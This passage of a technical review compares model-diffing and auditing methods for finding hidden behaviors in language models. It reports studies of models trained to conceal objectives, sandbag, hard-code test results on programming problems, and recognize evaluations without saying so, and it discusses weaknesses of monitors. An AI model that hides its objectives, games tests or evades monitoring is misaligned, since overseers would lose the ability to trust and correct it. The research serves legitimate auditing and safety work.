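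This is a good result for the Delta-Crosscoder, but it doesn't transfer to the DFC. The Delta-Crosscoder leaves the norms free, so they can settle at 0.5 when the models don't differ. A DFC trained on two identical models would still assign 5% of its dictionary exclusively to each copy. A useful test would measure how many of those features remain after the later steps, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report one. Two models trained separately on the same data would be a better control, because they would have different internal coordinates but few real differences in behavior.

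Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, came close to this setup. They trained two small five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary "dense" model and the other a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With their final crosscoder, they found 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

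About 18% of the features counted as exclusive even though both models had learned from the same text. This suggests a difference in architecture alone can produce thousands of exclusive features. But the team used generous cutoffs, counting a feature as exclusive if its norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, and they did not examine what the features represent. They also had to retune the crosscoder, because the penalty on designated shared features worked only at about 70% of the normal penalty, rather than the 10% to 20% that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had used.

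Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much such models share, because many of its "shared" features had vectors pointing in unrelated directions. This argument is weak because separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even a perfectly shared concept would probably have vectors pointing in unrelated directions.

### Representation, concept and behavior

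Calling a feature exclusive to Qwen can mean three things, each needing different evidence: only Qwen represents something in this particular way, only Qwen has the concept, or the feature makes Qwen behave differently from Llama.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only a difference in representation. They write that a party-alignment feature in Qwen's part does not mean that Llama is unaware of the concept, only that Llama has no direct linear equivalent of Qwen's direction. This answers the objection that Llama obviously knows about the Chinese Communist Party. It also makes the finding less important, because an auditor cares about a difference in representation only if it comes with a difference in behavior, and the duplicated safety features show that it often doesn't.

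They test a feature's effect on behavior by steering, and adding the feature provides different evidence from subtracting it. With the American exceptionalism feature, only adding it had a notable effect. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can produce the behavior, but not that it has any role in Llama's ordinary answers.

Kassem and colleagues studied a model that had been trained to hold a false belief, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model, which had not received this training, correctly rejected the claim, but it endorsed the claim when the team added the feature they had found. Adding a feature can thus produce behavior that a model does not normally show.

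The party-alignment feature in Qwen passes the harder test. Subtracting it ended a refusal, so it probably contributes to that refusal. The case for the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B is less certain, because subtracting it also made the answers less coherent, and a damaged model might stop refusing for other reasons.

The researchers also report that steering the other model had almost no effect, which they take as further evidence of exclusivity. It is unclear how they steered it, because a Qwen-only feature in a DFC has a Llama vector of length zero. For the second pair of models, they say they steered "the corresponding feature" but don't explain which vector they added. If they added the zero vector, it could not have had any effect. If they used the linear map to translate the feature's vector, the result has the same weakness as the exclusivity score.

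Jiralerspong's general answer to false positives is that later verification will filter them out. Steering tests remove features that have no effect, but they can't remove a shared feature that the DFC has wrongly listed as exclusive, because that feature does affect its own model's behavior. The hiking-trail feature passed both the steering filter and the exclusivity test. To establish that two models behave differently, an auditor has to ask both the same questions without steering and compare the answers. The auditor can use the feature to choose those questions.

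### Where a behavior came from

Finding a real difference does not show what caused it. Qwen's party alignment could come from deliberate training, from Chinese web text that censors had already filtered, or from both. Llama's American exceptionalism could simply come from the amount of American writing in its training data. An auditor may need to know the cause, since an intended restriction and an accident call for different responses. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the cause and leave the question to future work.

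Comparing Qwen with its own base model might show whether the feature existed before fine-tuning. But the DFC struggles with this kind of comparison. In preliminary experiments it produced "mirror features", a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had encountered earlier. Other crosscoders work better here, but Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-only feature was new or whether fine-tuning had only changed when an existing one becomes active.

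## How comparing internals measures up against other ways of auditing

Nobody knows how many differences between Llama and Qwen the DFC missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a "model organism", a model with a hidden behavior they planted, and giving it to auditors who don't know what the behavior is. The researchers can then score an auditing method by how often auditors using it identify the behavior.

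### Auditing games

In an auditing game, teams of people audit a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known one in 2025, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on 52 false claims about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model learned to write answers that would score well if the claims were true, and further training taught it to hide this.

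Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe in *AuditBench* an auditing game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used SAEs, probing prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the internals helped and how much the training data did. The game took place before Jiralerspong and Bricken published the DFC, so it did not test that method.

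In a more recent auditing game, auditors had a harder time with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on certain tasks. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly.

### AuditBench

Games with human players are slow, and the players can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

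The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model, and the team gave it one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the audited model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, which can bring out things the audited model hides when it answers as an assistant.

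Tools that read or change internals did worse than the prompting tools. On the easiest models to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall. The prompting tools also failed on the hardest models, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

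SAEs did help with one behavior, skepticism toward AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behavior, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. But with either of two prompting tools, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The same could happen in Jiralerspong and Bricken's screen-and-verify workflow, because a feature's explanation is also only a clue that somebody has to turn into the right question.

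None of AuditBench's tools compared two models, so it doesn't test diffing. Its SAE tool listed the features that were most active on generic prompts, and the original Llama presumably has most of those too. Comparing the two models might filter them out and make the useful clues easier to see. The original Llama is public, so researchers could try this.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Most model organisms are fine-tuned versions of a known model, and comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is difficult for the DFC. In work on this problem, Jiralerspong, Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations only slightly and on few tokens, so the usual bias toward shared features is especially likely to hide the change.

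Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a second training target, the difference between the two models' activations:

difference = fine-tuned activation − base activation

predicted difference = f₁(t₁ − b₁) + f₂(t₂ − b₂) + …

delta loss = ‖difference − predicted difference‖²

Here f is a feature's strength, t its vector for the fine-tuned model and b its vector for the base model. The sum includes only the non-shared features, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. Training adds 0.005 times the delta loss to the ordinary reconstruction loss. A small change barely affects the ordinary loss, but the delta loss depends only on how well the non-shared features explain that change. The team also has each model answer 100,000 prompts and runs both models on all of the answers, so that the training text reflects the effects of fine-tuning.

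The team tested ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word it was not supposed to say, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The other six had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each organism, the team examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one feature had the expected effect when they steered with it and was most active on relevant text.

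The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The next best, a crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded on six. For a standard crosscoder with 200 active features, the paper lists five successes in one section and counts four in another, but the ranking is the same either way.

The paper includes the DFC among the earlier methods that don't solve the problem, but the team did not run it, so the 10-to-6 result is not a comparison with the DFC. The result is also a little too favorable, because the team judged the features knowing what each model had learned, and steering with the cat feature had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, the team trained the crosscoder partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. When they left that data out in two settings, the crosscoder still found the features.

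In a blind check, GPT-5.2 guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from five example texts and two steered answers. The team compared the scores from this check with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method that needs no feature dictionary. ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and translates the result into words. An AI agent then uses those words to question the model.

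The two methods did about equally well on the false facts and the harmful advice, and both got perfect scores on the secret word. ADL did better on the liking for cats. The comparison is rough because the team did not rerun ADL, and GPT-5.2 could not question the model. Still, if ADL's subtracting and averaging works about as well, training a crosscoder is hard to justify for this kind of audit.

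Some evidence suggests that the DFC can work on fine-tuned models when the change is large. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that others had trained to call software tools. Steering with one exclusive DFC feature raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, the increase was 57.5 points using two features and peaked at 70 points using 33. But the researchers chose the features by comparing their activity on tool-use text and general text, so they already knew which difference they wanted to find.

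### Comparing answers

An auditor can also compare two models without looking inside either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped the recurring notes. The language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables", and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

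In the study, a language model summarized the two models' answers about as well as a method based on an SAE did. However, the SAE belonged to a third model that read those answers, so the study doesn't test crosscoders.

The researchers tried both methods on three pairs of models:

- **A Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, compared with the original.** Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The difference appeared in only 3.4% of the answers, but it always pointed to the right model. Only the language model noticed that the trained model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average instead of 496.
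- **Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found undocumented changes in style. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview.
- **A Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, compared with the original.** Both methods missed the assumption. The researchers later checked the answers and found that the model had never stated it, since few of the prompts gave it any reason to.

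The researchers suggest that access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but they did not test this.

A fixed set of prompts can miss behavior that none of them trigger. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind therefore built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts. An agent questions both models for up to ten turns and can ask for five answers at a time. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times on each pair of models with a different starting prompt each time.

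The agents found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds a suicide helpline when it refuses a request about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro does so only if the user mentions self-harm. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly names the hero "Elias Thorne" in stories about a brave member of some profession. Probably nobody would have written an evaluation for that. Jiralerspong and Bricken's complaint about evaluations is therefore a good argument for diffing in general, but not for diffing internals specifically.

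The Google DeepMind team also tested whether comparison itself helps. They gave a model subtle quirks, such as writing 10% more or using different indentation in Python code. One agent compared this model with the original, while another examined it alone. Neither agent used the models' internals. The agent that compared the two models almost always scored higher, which is good support for Jiralerspong's basic idea.

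The agents also failed to find the assumption about gender. They reported other differences between the two Gemma models, and the ones the team checked seemed real. For instance, the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting. The team attributes the failure to the model organism, whose training had side effects that were easier to notice than the intended behavior.

### Comparing scores and neurons

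Kocher and colleagues use slightly more than a model's answers. Their method, Diff Mining, compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it chooses one. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary text and subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's. At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then count which tokens were recorded most often. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher score in unrelated text, even if the score is still too low for the word to appear in an answer.

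They tried this on an open copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 false claims, even though the model was trained to hide those claims. The tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the programming language. With Spanish text, they also found color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

This first pass was useful and took little effort, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "aluminum" would still have to work out what the model does with them.

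In a separate test, the team added up to two parts of ordinary text for every part of fine-tuning data, which makes the effects of fine-tuning harder to detect. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and an AI agent given its list of tokens made better guesses about the fine-tuning.

Auditors can also compare internals without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors.

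These less compute-intensive methods can't currently compare Llama with Qwen. The two models have no matching neurons, and Diff Mining needs models that split text into the same tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure for matching text could help remove this token requirement. For now, the main alternatives to the DFC for comparing models with different architectures are methods that compare the models' answers.

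### Use on deployed models

Anthropic has used diffing on at least one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's 2025 system card, the safety report published with it, has a section on "logit diff amplification". This method also subtracts one model's logits from another's, but then amplifies the difference while the model writes, so that rare behaviors appear more often. Kocher and colleagues point out that too much amplification makes the text incoherent.

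Anthropic's researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5's internals at different stages of its training. On tests for misaligned behavior, the SAE features that had grown the most included some for fake or suspicious content, which suggested the model had become better at recognizing tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses this work on "evaluation awareness" as the first example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The work is a better example of what comparing internals can do for a deployed model than the hypothetical one about GPT-4o, but it compared two stages of one model and used an SAE instead of a crosscoder.

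Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a tool that interprets one model's activations without comparing them with another model's. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model translates an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

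AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the same tool than without it, and could succeed with it even when they lacked the model's training data. AuditBench's poor results for tools that read internals may therefore reflect the weaknesses of those particular tools more than the limits of reading internals in general. But this tool also competes with the DFC, since it gives an auditor readable descriptions without requiring a second model.

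Auditors may need tools that examine models' internals more as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

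### What answers don't show, and what it costs to look inside

Comparing internals is worth the extra work if it reveals important differences that an auditor would miss by comparing answers. Evaluation awareness is a good candidate for such a difference, since a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test can give the same answers as a model that would behave well anyway.

The assumption about the user's gender is a less clear case. It can show up in an answer if the user asks what to wear to a wedding, so the auditor has to think of the right question. A feature for the assumption would help with that, but a crosscoder might not find one. Kassem and colleagues successfully tested the secret-word model, which the same researchers also made from Gemma 2 9B, but they did not test the gender model.

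The DFC's main findings don't settle the question either. Qwen's refusals about Tiananmen Square and GPT-OSS-20B's refusals about song lyrics also show up in the models' answers, so a diffing agent could have found both by asking about those subjects. It is unclear how likely that is, because the two studies that compared answers did not include these pairs of models.

The methods also differ in what they require:

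| Method | Access to both models | Amount of data | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFC | Weights | 100 million pairs of activations | About 600 flagged features |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Weights, same architecture | About 200 million tokens | Three features |
| Diff Mining | Logits, same tokens | 1,000 texts, 30 tokens from each | A list of 100 tokens |
| Summaries of answers | Answers only | Answers to 1,000 prompts | A list of hypotheses |
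| Diffing agents | Answers only | 50 investigations of up to ten turns | Up to 50 findings |

Access is the biggest obstacle for outside auditors, who can't train a crosscoder on a closed model unless its developer cooperates. Compute is less of a problem, at least for small models, since the DFC for Llama and Qwen took about two days to train on a few chips. Reviewing the results takes more effort, because the auditor still has to steer with the flagged features and question both models, whereas a diffing agent has already questioned both before it reports a difference.
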